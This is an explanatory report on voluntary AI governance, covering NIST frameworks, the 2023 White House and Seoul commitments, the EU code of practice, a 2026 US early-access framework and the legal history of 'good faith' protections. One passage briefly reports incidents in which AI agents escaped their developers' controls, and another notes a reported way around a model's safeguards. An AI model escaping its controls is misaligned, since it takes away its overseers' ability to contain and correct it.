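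In March 2023, the Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy said that voluntary approaches had brought real improvements, but that the lack of mandatory requirements had led to "inadequate and inconsistent outcomes." This shows that the White House had accepted much of the critics' case, though it doesn't prove that NIST's framework failed, because nobody knows how secure companies would have been without it. Four months later, the administration announced voluntary commitments from AI companies.

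### The wording that moved into AI law

Congress had already extended the cybersecurity approach to AI. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021 as part of a defense bill, directs NIST to develop "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems." The table compares the act with the 2014 law.

| Subject | Cybersecurity law, 2014 | AI law, 2020 |
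|---|---|---|
| Role of industry | "Industry-led" | NIST works "in collaboration with" public and private organizations |
| Contents | "Standards, guidelines, best practices, methodologies, procedures, and processes" | The same list |
| Existing standards | NIST must "incorporate voluntary consensus standards and industry best practices" | The same phrase |
| Limits | NIST must not require specific solutions, specific technology products or services, or a particular way of making them | NIST must not require specific technology products or services |

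Both laws amend the statute that governs NIST, and they share two eight-word sequences about what a voluntary framework should contain. These shared passages are much stronger evidence of borrowing than the word "voluntary" alone. Given the dates as well, the drafters of the AI law very likely worked from the cybersecurity law. They may also have looked at Obama's order, which used the same phrase about voluntary consensus standards. That phrase goes back to the standards policy of the 1990s.

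The limits are even older. Under S. 3414, the bill that failed in 2012, no security practice could require a specific commercial technology product, or require that a product be "designed, developed, or manufactured in a particular manner." The 2014 law repeats that phrase. Its sponsor, Senator Jay Rockefeller, had also co-sponsored S. 3414. The AI law keeps the limit on requiring particular products but drops the limit on dictating how companies make them.

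It also drops the words "industry-led." Companies still had a large part in writing the AI framework, but Congress did not give them the leading role that the Chamber had sought for business in cybersecurity.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST asked for comments on the AI framework in July 2021. It published a concept paper that December and full drafts in March and August 2022, and held three workshops. More than 240 organizations sent comments. Congress had already decided that the framework would be voluntary, so the word cannot have come from these comments. They could only affect what companies would be asked to do.

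The concept paper proposed the same three parts as the cybersecurity framework: a core, profiles and tiers. The final version, published in January 2023 as the AI Risk Management Framework, kept the core and profiles but dropped the tiers, which made it harder to compare how thoroughly two companies manage their risks.

The core has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Each function has categories and subcategories that describe outcomes, as in the cybersecurity framework. Suppose a bank wants to use AI to screen loan applications. Under "govern," it decides who is responsible for the system. Under "map," it identifies the people the system could harm. Under "measure," it tests whether the system wrongly rejects some groups more often than others. Under "manage," it decides whether to use the system, fix it or abandon it. The bank can use profiles to compare its current practice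 with its target, as the water company did.

The AI and cybersecurity frameworks have the same author and much of the same structure, and the laws behind them share several long phrases. These similarities support Kaminski's claim that the AI framework descends from the cybersecurity one.

The approach was harder to apply to AI. In cybersecurity, NIST could refer companies to established standards for each outcome, because engineers had spent decades writing them. AI had far fewer standards in 2023, and experts disagreed about how to measure qualities such as fairness. Congress had told NIST to build on voluntary consensus standards, but in many cases none existed yet, so companies had more freedom to decide what counted as good enough.

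NIST nonetheless recommends in the framework that if an AI system presents unacceptable risks, including catastrophic ones, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until people can manage the risks. Taken literally, this is stricter than many binding laws. But a company that ignores it breaks no rule, and each company decides for itself which risks are unacceptable.

A voluntary framework is fairly easy for a new government to change. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework.

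### The White House commitments

On July 21, 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. "Voluntary" now meant something different from what it means in NIST's frameworks, which a company can ignore without breaking a promise. The seven companies were free not to make their commitments, but once they had made them publicly, others could accuse them of breaking them.

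The companies made eight commitments:

- to have people inside and outside the company test models for dangers such as help with biological or cyber attacks
- to share information about risks with governments and one another
- to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
- to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws
- to develop ways of showing users that AI generated a piece of audio or video
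- to report publicly on what their models can and can't do
- to prioritize research on risks to society
- to build AI that helps with major problems such as disease and climate change.

Several of these promises applied only to models more powerful than any then available. The document set no deadlines and named nobody to check the results. Breaches of some promises, such as the one to prioritize research, would be hard to detect.

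The companies promised to join a forum for developing and adopting shared standards, and the text gives NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as an example of such standards. This shows that the drafters had the framework in mind, but not that they took the word "voluntary" from it. The White House would probably have called these duties voluntary anyway, because no statute let it impose them.

Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. Within a week of the first commitments, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that made it mandatory for developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The companies' own promises still stood,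 but they have kept them unevenly. Trump's June 2026 order on early access to models again calls for a "voluntary framework."

It is unclear whether the 2023 commitments still apply. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force. They did not say which government's regulations would count, or who would decide. A company could argue that the EU AI Act or California's SB 53 has replaced some of its commitments, though neither law covers the subjects of all eight.

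### The Seoul commitments

On May 21, 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom, sixteen companies agreed to the next set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies included most of the leading American developers, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, and China's Zhipu AI.

The drafters clearly used the White House text. A paragraph on current best practices repeats most of the 2023 commitments in the same order, including, word for word, the promise to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights." The documents are less than a year apart, and several companies signed both.

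The main promise, which was new, was that each company would publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company would define thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable unless the company reduced it, and explain what it would do as a model approached them. If it could not keep the risk below a threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model.

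For example, a company might set its threshold at the point where a model gives people without scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon. If tests showed that a new model had reached it, the company would have to add safeguards and show that they worked, or keep the model off the market. But the company chooses the threshold, runs many of the tests and judges the safeguards. The commitments say that it should take account of outside views, including its home government's where appropriate, but they leave the final decision to the company.

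The deadline made this promise easier to check than most of the White House ones, because anyone could see whether a company had published a framework by then. About a dozen companies had published one by the Paris summit or in the following months, but several had not. The frameworks differed considerably in detail, as the commitments allowed. California's SB 53 has since made part of the promise compulsory. The largest frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, though they still set their own thresholds.

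## When does something called voluntary become binding?

No statute required companies to make the White House or Seoul commitments or to use NIST's frameworks, but voluntary texts can have legal consequences. A regulator can treat a broken promise as deception, a customer can write a framework into a contract, and a statute can reward companies that follow a standard. Officials may also have other powers to use against a company that refuses to cooperate.

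### Broken promises as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. The agency considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then letting others see it. No general federal privacy law had required Facebook to make that promise. Facebook settled by accepting an order governing its future conduct, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over the FTC's claim that the company had violated the order.

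The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, so the large penalty came only at the second stage. AI commitments would also be harder to enforce than Facebook's promise. If a developer tells customers that outside experts test every model before release, then releases one without outside testing, the statement is plainly false and some customers may have relied on it. But a promise to prioritize research on risks to society is too vague to support a similar case. A company can also announce that it is dropping a promise, after which customers have less reason to feel misled. The ban on deception therefore requires companies to describe their safety practices accurately, but not to keep following them.

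### Contracts and agency rules

President Trump ordered federal agencies in 2017 to use NIST's cybersecurity framework, which remained voluntary for private companies. Some of NIST's other guidance becomes binding on contractors when an agency writes it into their contracts. For example, one NIST publication lists 110 security requirements for companies that hold sensitive government information. The Defense Department includes it in contracts and has contractors report a score between −203 and 110.

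In 2021 the contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104. A consultant told the company in 2022 that its real score was −142, but it did not correct the figure until 2023, after the government had subpoenaed it. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle claims under the False Claims Act, which penalizes people who cheat the government. The company did not have to bid for the contracts, but signing them bound it to follow the guidance.

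The federal government's 2026 framework for advanced AI models could also become binding. TechTarget pointed out that it might not be voluntary in practice for companies that sell to federal agencies or bid for contracts.

### Standards that earn a legal defense

A 2018 Ohio law gives companies a defense against lawsuits claiming that poor security caused a data breach, if their written security program reasonably conforms to NIST's cybersecurity framework or another listed standard. The legislators said they wanted to encourage voluntary action and were not setting a minimum standard. A company that ignores the framework breaks no rule, but if sued, it has to persuade the court in some other way that its security was reasonable.

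Texas used the same technique in its 2025 AI law, which bans certain AI practices, such as designing systems to encourage self-harm. The bans apply to every company, whether or not it follows NIST's AI risk management guidance for generative AI, but a company that substantially complies with that guidance has a defense if it finds its own violation through an internal review.

Such a defense is more useful when the underlying duty is vague. If a law demands "reasonable" security, a company will want a clear way to prove that it complied. Its lawyers and insurers may then treat the optional standard as compulsory, although no regulator has asked them to.

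### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is optional, but it covers duties that are compulsory under the AI Act. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with systemic risk have additional duties on testing, incidents and security. These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

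Signing the code is optional. Under Articles 53 and 55, a provider may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonized standard is available. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonized standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance." The Commission approved the code as adequate on August 1, 2025.

Following the code protects a provider slightly less than following a harmonized standard, which creates a presumption of conformity. The code is only a recognized way for a provider to argue that it complies. Signing still has practical advantages. The Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and that other providers may receive more requests for information. It must also take commitments under the code into account when setting fines, and it promised signatories some leniency in the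 first year.

A signatory that departs from the code can still comply with the law, but it loses its easiest argument that it complied and has to show that it met the duty some other way.

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with almost a thousand participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere. They published three drafts before the final version.

| Version | Form | Systemic risks that companies must assess |
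|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | An outline with many open questions | Six types, including large-scale discrimination |
| December 2024 | More detail, with performance indicators for measuring compliance | Discrimination still on the main list |
| March 2025 | 18 commitments, without the indicators | Four types, with discrimination moved to a list of risks to consider |
| July 2025 (final) | 12 commitments, in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security | The same four types, plus any others that the company identifies |

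The four types of systemic risk are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. In the final version, companies must consider fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks, so discrimination can still count as one. But a company can more easily conclude that it doesn't. Removing the indicators also gave companies more discretion, because the indicators had been meant to show whether a company had done enough.

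The drafters kept a requirement for outside evaluation of the riskiest models, but a company can skip it if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator.

By the start of August 2025, about 25 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list. Meta and xAI have the same legal duties as the full signatories, so Meta has to justify its own methods in every area the code covers, and xAI has to do so for transparency and copyright.

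### The US framework of 2026

The American government used a different kind of pressure in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. By early May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the leading labs thought they needed to work with the government to avoid "more draconian steps." Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had just agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models.

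Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models," using a classified test of their cyber abilities. The order also calls for a voluntary framework that would give the government early access to models. Developers would be able to ask whether a model is covered and help choose the "trusted partners" that would use it before the public. Victoria Espinel, who leads a trade group for software companies, welcomed this as a "voluntary and phased approach," according to TechTarget.

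The disclaimer of licensing states only that nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory license, and the order separately preserves agencies' existing legal powers. An agency with some other legal power to stop a release could therefore use it without contradicting the text. A company also cannot sue to enforce the order.

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive suspending all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, and the directive covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company disabled both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

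Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration, which found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that recalling models for such a narrow problem would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to everyone. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute.

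Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the government its plans and the model's abilities. On June 26, it announced a limited preview, which the government had requested. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the roughly 20 participating companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had "shared" their participation with the government. OpenAI called the limit a short-term step and objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default." According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI presented its own situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's.

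The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on June 30, according to a company notice quoted by Willison (2026). A week later OpenAI announced a public launch for July 9, after further government testing. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had given a "green light." A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decided when and how widely to release their models.

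The framework was ready by the August deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, and Data Privacy and Security Insider reports that they submitted their edits jointly. Companies at a White House meeting on August 4 agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026), but the administration did not plan to publish the framework. The executive order classifies the cyber test and the threshold for covered models but not the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" a document just because it was unclassified.

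Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that five Democratic senators asked the administration on August 3 for a public framework. On September 1 the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the framework's text, the names of its participants and its legal basis. Allen (2026) describes the case in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The government replied on October 30 that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the government's index of these records, which include a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models." The only record the government offered on the framework's legal authority is a draft executive order from May.

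Outsiders can't trace the framework's wording as they can the GDPR's, because they don't have the drafts or the companies' edits. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### The argument that this is licensing

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. He reasons that the government now decides what standards models must meet, who sees them early and when the public can use them. He sees the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, which he thinks OpenAI must have noticed two weeks later.

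Critics on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the program "de facto involuntary licensing" and says that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to qualify. This uncertainty makes the program worse for companies than an ordinary license in one respect, because a statute requiring a license would normally contain criteria, a deadline and some way to appeal. Congress has also exempted decisions under the main export-control statute from much of the usual court review of agency action.

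| Part of the obligation | Executive Order 14409 | Anthropic, June | OpenAI, June and July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes it | Developers that choose to take part | Anthropic | OpenAI, which agreed to a request |
| What triggers it | A model's cyber abilities | A reported way around Fable's safeguards | The government's concern about the model's cyber abilities |
| What standard applies | Up to 30 days' early access for the government | No access for foreign nationals | Release to a small group first |
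| Who judges | The National Security Agency decides which models are covered | The Commerce Department | Disputed |
| What follows a refusal | Nothing under the order | Penalties under export law | Unknown |

The administration has a reasonable legal point. OpenAI received a request, not a directive, and no public document says what would have happened if it had refused. It may have agreed partly because of its own caution about the model. But the government had just shown that it could take a rival's products off the market within hours, so OpenAI could hardly have assumed that refusing was safe.

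The index of withheld records also casts doubt on the claim that companies alone decide the scope of a release. According to Bot Mutiny, 28 of the records are emails or letters to AI labs naming the partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest dates from June 25, the day before OpenAI's announcement. The government said it had drawn the names from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. A company may have joined this process freely, but officials then seem to have had a say in which customers it could serve.

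Both sides overstate what the disclaimer does. The White House official cited it as a bar on mandatory licensing, though it only limits what one section of the order authorizes. Conner calls the administration's conduct a "stark contradiction" of it, but the Commerce Department relied on a different power. "Licensing in practice" fairly describes what happened in June and July. Whether it also describes the framework depends on seven pages that the public hasn't seen, and on how officials treat the first company that declines to take part.

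Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that another administration might also have acted against Mythos. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict such models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic asked for something similar on the day it withdrew its models, so the critics mostly object to how the government used its power rather than to its having such power.

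### Did companies keep their White House promises?

The 2023 commitments had no such power behind them, and the White House set up no system to check whether companies kept them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues checked by breaking the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. For example, they split the commitment on protecting model weights into three questions about cybersecurity, insider threats and limits on staff access.

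For each of the 16 companies, the researchers searched what the company itself had published up to the end of 2024. A company received a point if its documents showed that it had met the indicator, and otherwise received nothing. Two researchers scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator separately. They agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. A company's score is:

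score = indicators met ÷ 30

OpenAI met 25 indicators and scored 83.3%, the highest result. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, and Amazon and Meta 66.7% each. Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, came last with 13.3%. The average was about 53%. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but its individual company scores average 17%.) The average for encouraging outsiders to report flaws was 34.4%, and only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for sharing safety information with the government.

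These scores measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish how they fulfilled them, and a company may have good reasons not to reveal how it protects its model weights. A score of zero therefore doesn't prove that a company broke its commitment. Other features of the method raise the scores. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images because they make no models that produce them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

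The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because a company that would have tested its models anyway gets the same score as one that started testing because of its promise. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, well above the eight that followed in September 2023, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already matched the promises better.

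In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public that March and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later, with few details about outside testing. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. The text left room for argument about how much a company had to publish and when, and no court or agency had the job of deciding who was right.

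### Learning before law, or delaying it

Supporters of voluntary measures argue that legislators should see what works before making it compulsory. Wang and colleagues accept that such measures let companies try different methods, pursue goals other than minimizing legal risk, and follow one approach in several countries. Safety frameworks are the best example of a voluntary measure that later became compulsory. According to SB 53's findings, leading developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, so California's legislators had real examples to work from when they made frameworks compulsory for the largest developers.

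In the same findings, the legislators also wrote that some developers' reporting was inadequate, which supports the critics. A company can skip a voluntary program, join and do only part of what it promised, or gain a reputation for responsibility without changing anything. After a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' controls, Mackenzie Arnold of the LawAI research institute said voluntary reports from companies had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reporting, with power to investigate.

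Voluntary programs may also delay laws by giving opponents of legislation an alternative to cite. The US Chamber of Commerce cited NIST's cybersecurity framework when it argued against new mandates. It is hard to prove that the 2023 commitments delayed AI legislation, since Congress had failed for decades to pass a general privacy law and might not have passed an AI law anyway.

The risk of waiting to legislate depends partly on how fast the technology changes. Winter and Bullock warn in *Radical Optionality* that experts often underestimate exponential trends, as the International Energy Agency did with solar power for over a decade. A detailed law based on a poor forecast could soon be useless, which is a reason to experiment first. But legislators who wait for clear evidence of danger may get it too late to respond.

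The argument for learning is much stronger when outsiders can see the results. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments specify what a company must do and what evidence would be enough, and that companies publish a progress report, perhaps six months after signing. The 2023 commitments had neither feature, so two years later researchers had to piece together what had happened from blog posts and technical reports.

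The 2026 framework is even harder to learn from. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organizations from across the political spectrum asked President Trump to publish it. They accepted that he might need to withhold parts for national security. But they argued that members of Congress needed to see it while working on AI legislation, and that sharing it only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers.

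## What did "good faith" protect before AI laws used it?

A company that volunteers information risks being sued if the information turns out to be wrong. Legislators have often reduced this kind of risk by protecting people who act in "good faith." Some of these laws require only honesty, a subjective standard because it depends on what the person believed. Others also require reasonable conduct, which makes the standard partly objective.

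The Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law on sales, checks and loans that US states have adopted, has used both tests. Its general definition of good faith was once only "honesty in fact," but merchants selling goods also had to observe "reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing in the trade." CALI's *Official Comments to Article 1*, which contains the drafters' notes, describes how later amendments extended the stricter test to nearly everyone the code covers.

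The change decided *Maine Family Federal Credit Union v. Sun Life Assurance Company of Canada* (1999), a dispute over stolen insurance money. An insurer had issued three checks, together worth over $120,000, to the children of a man who had died. Two swindlers persuaded the children to sign the checks over, and one of the swindlers deposited the checks at a credit union, which let him withdraw the money immediately. The insurer stopped payment the next day, but he had emptied the account before the credit union found out. The credit union was left $42,366.56 short.

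To collect the money despite the fraud, the credit union had to show that it had accepted the checks in good faith. Nobody disputed its honesty, and the Supreme Judicial Court of Maine thought it would have passed the old test, which lawyers called the "pure heart and empty head" standard. But Maine had adopted the stricter definition in 1993, and a jury found that the credit union did not meet it. The credit union had followed federal rules, and an expert testified that most credit unions in Maine had similar policies. However, its own policy allowed it to hold large out-of-state checks for up to nine days, and it had not done so. The court upheld the jury's finding, though for a separate reason it overturned the part of the judgment that favored the insurer. The court said that following an industry's standards is not enough if those standards are not reasonably designed to produce fair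 dealing.

The UCC's added test concerns fairness, not care, so a careless bank can still act in good faith. The Maine court complained that this distinction was hard to apply or explain to a jury, since the code does not define "fair dealing." The idea of an objective test was much older than the amendments. English judges had used one in 1824, and the drafters of the original UCC had considered and rejected another that banks opposed.

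### Who has to prove it

The credit union had to prove its own good faith. Under other laws, the person suing must prove that the defendant lacked it. When there is little evidence, who has the burden of proof can decide the case. Suppose a company forecasts that its sales will double, they fall instead, and no record survives of how the managers reached the figure. The company will probably lose if it must prove good faith, but it will probably win if an investor must prove bad faith.

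CALI's *Good Faith*, a lesson for law students, points out that subjective dishonesty is hard to prove without documents. Unreasonable behavior by a bank is easier to show, because another banker can testify about what a reasonable bank would have done. A law that tests only honesty and puts the burden of proof on the person suing therefore gives defendants strong protection.

### Company filings and forecasts

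Under section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, a person responsible for a false or misleading statement in certain official filings can owe damages to investors who relied on the statement and traded at a price it affected. The defendant can avoid liability by proving that "he acted in good faith and had no knowledge" that the statement was false or misleading, according to the text on FindLaw. The burden of proof is on the defendant because the defendant knows most about how the mistake happened. Congress wanted investors to be able to trust filings, but this defense protected people who made honest mistakes from having to pay damages.

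Congress later repeated the defense almost word for word in a law on bonds issued under indentures, the contracts that set out bondholders' rights. The shared passage in the GovInfo text is long enough to be good evidence of copying.

Forecasts raised a different problem, because even a careful forecast can be wrong. Until the early 1970s, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) prohibited them in filings because it considered them unreliable and feared that inexperienced investors would trust them too much. But investors wanted to know what managers expected, so in 1973 the SEC decided to permit forecasts and protect companies that made them. The SEC's *Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements* (1994) describes the long argument over how to do this.

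In 1977 an advisory committee recommended protecting forecasts that companies made in good faith and with a reasonable basis. It wanted the investor to prove that a forecast failed this test. The SEC worried that the burden of disproving a reasonable basis "could be insurmountable," so it also proposed a version that put the burden on the company. Several of the roughly 90 letters it received in response objected that the SEC's version would discourage companies from making forecasts and might be worse than having no rule.

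The SEC put the burden of proof on investors in 1979. It reasoned that they could get the evidence they needed through discovery, the procedure for obtaining documents and testimony from the other side in a lawsuit. The critics had asked for this in their letters, but the advisory committee had recommended it before they wrote, so the letters can't have been its original source.

The resulting rule, Rule 175, protects a forecast "unless it is shown" that the company had no reasonable basis for it or disclosed it "other than in good faith," according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). An investor has to prove only one of these, so the rule doesn't protect a chief executive who sincerely expects sales to double but has no reasonable basis for expecting it.

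Congress created a more generous protection in 1995. According to Wiggin and Dana's *Forward-Looking Statements Are Given Safe Harbor by Congress*, it covers forecasts that come with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. It also covers a forecast if the investor fails to prove that the person who made or approved it knew it was false or misleading. In many private lawsuits, therefore, an honest forecast no longer needs a reasonable basis.

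### Banks that report their customers

Banks must report suspicious transactions to the government, but an innocent customer may want to sue over a report. In 1992, Congress protected banks from liability for disclosing "any possible violation of law or regulation." The law does not mention good faith, and courts have disagreed about whether a bank must report in good faith to be protected.

In *Lopez v. First Union National Bank of Florida* (1997), a customer said that her bank had let federal officials see records of her electronic transfers at their oral request. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a bank needs "a good faith suspicion" that someone may have broken the law to be protected from such a suit. Nothing in the complaint showed that the bank had suspected her, so the court let that part of her case continue.

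The First Circuit took the opposite view in *AER Advisors, Inc. v. Fidelity Brokerage Services, LLC* (2019). William and Peter Deutsch, a father and son, owned millions of shares in a company called China Medical. They alleged that their broker, Fidelity, secretly lent out about 1.8 million of these shares, which helped cause a sudden rise in the price, and then reported the Deutsches for manipulating it. Regulators investigated Peter Deutsch and the family's financial adviser, who each had to spend hundreds of thousands of dollars, but took no action against either of them.

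The First Circuit assumed these allegations were true and still held that Fidelity was immune. It relied on an earlier case, where it had found that a draft of the 1992 law required good faith but the version Congress passed did not. The judges also thought such a requirement would invite courts to second-guess banks, which would then report less. Officials could filter out false reports, and the government could prosecute people who knowingly filed them.

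SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, supported Fidelity in its brief in *AER Advisors v. Fidelity Brokerage Services* (2018). It argued that under a narrower protection, regulators could punish firms for not reporting and customers could sue them for reporting. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2020, so the disagreement between courts remains.

The First Circuit's reading fits the text and drafting history better. But it denies innocent customers damages for a malicious report and leaves punishment to prosecutors. Customers may also struggle to learn what a bank wrote about them, because these reports are confidential by law.

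### Websites and copyright complaints

In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory posts, partly because it moderated its message boards. Four years earlier, a federal court had ruled in favor of CompuServe, which did not review posts in advance. The cases gave companies a reason not to moderate at all.

Section 230 of the Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1996, removed this disincentive. One part protects websites from liability for what their users post. Another protects "any action voluntarily taken in good faith" to restrict material that the provider "considers to be" obscene, violent, harassing or otherwise objectionable. The word "voluntarily" makes clear that Congress was encouraging moderation without requiring it. The words "considers to be" make the provider's own opinion central, and the law does not explicitly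 require that opinion to be reasonable. In 2020 the Justice Department asked Congress to require an objectively reasonable belief, but Congress did not change the law.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 sets a good-faith standard for three parties in a dispute over online material. A copyright owner who asks a website to remove a video must state a "good faith belief" that the use is unauthorized. The website is generally not liable to the user who posted the video for removing it in good faith. The user can ask for its return by swearing to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake. These rules let websites act quickly without deciding who is right.

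A copyright owner's belief can be honest but wrong. In 2007 Universal Music had YouTube remove a 29-second video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song, and the child's mother sued. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Universal had to consider whether the video was fair use, a use the law permits without the owner's consent. If Universal had done so and honestly concluded that it was not, the court would have accepted that conclusion even if it disagreed. This rule gives owners some reason to think before they complain, but it doesn't require their conclusion to be correct or even reasonable.

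The same 1998 act has an exception for people who break digital locks to test computer security. It covers "good faith testing, investigating, or correcting" of a security flaw, but only with permission from the computer's owner or operator. Independent researchers therefore had little protection if a company did not want anyone to examine its product.

### Threat warnings and security research

In 2015 Congress wanted companies to warn one another and the government about hackers. Companies feared lawsuits over information they shared or warnings they received and did not act on. According to the Congressional Research Service (2015), two House bills protected a "good faith" failure to act, but the Senate bill did not.

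*House Passes Cybersecurity Information Sharing Bills* (Pagano and Thomas, 2015) quotes the liability section of one House bill, which uses "good faith" in two ways. The bill protected companies for monitoring their systems and sharing warnings only if they did so in good faith. But it also covered "a good faith failure to act," which extended protection to companies that did nothing. If a hospital received a warning about a dangerous email address, wrongly decided that it was harmless and did not block it, patients whose records were stolen through that address might have been unable to sue.

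The final law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, left good faith out of its liability section. It protects companies that monitor and share information in the way the law prescribes, so a company claiming protection must show that it followed those rules rather than that it acted in good faith. The law also creates no duty to act on a warning.

The Justice Department addressed security research again in May 2022, in its *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* policy. The Act, the main federal law against hacking, prohibits unauthorized access to computers, and researchers feared that it covered their work. The policy directs prosecutors to decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant's conduct "consisted of, and the defendant intended, good-faith security research." Besides having a good motive, the researcher must work in a way designed to avoid harm, and the information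 must be used mainly to make devices, services or their users safer. The policy gives extortion as an example of bad faith.

The department cites and reproduces the definition in a 2021 recommendation by the Register of Copyrights, the head of the US Copyright Office. The core phrase, "good-faith testing, investigation, and/or correction of a security flaw," closely follows the 1998 act. But the 2022 definition omits a major condition of that act, permission from the computer's owner.

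The protection is still weak. The policy gives researchers no right they can enforce in court, and Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* points out that companies can still sue them. Andrew Crocker of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the policy "an important step forward" but thought it did not go far enough. His response appears in Dissent's 2022 blog post, *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start*.

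### Does good faith reward ignorance?

Most of these rules protect people whom the state wants to speak, report or investigate. They differ in how much they demand in return.

| Rule | What the state wanted | Must the conduct be reasonable? | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 18, 1934 | Accurate filings | No explicit test | The defendant must prove good faith and lack of knowledge |
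| Rule 175, 1979 | Company forecasts | Yes | The investor must prove bad faith or the lack of a reasonable basis |
| Bank reports, 1992 | Reports of possible crimes | No | In the First Circuit, good faith is irrelevant |
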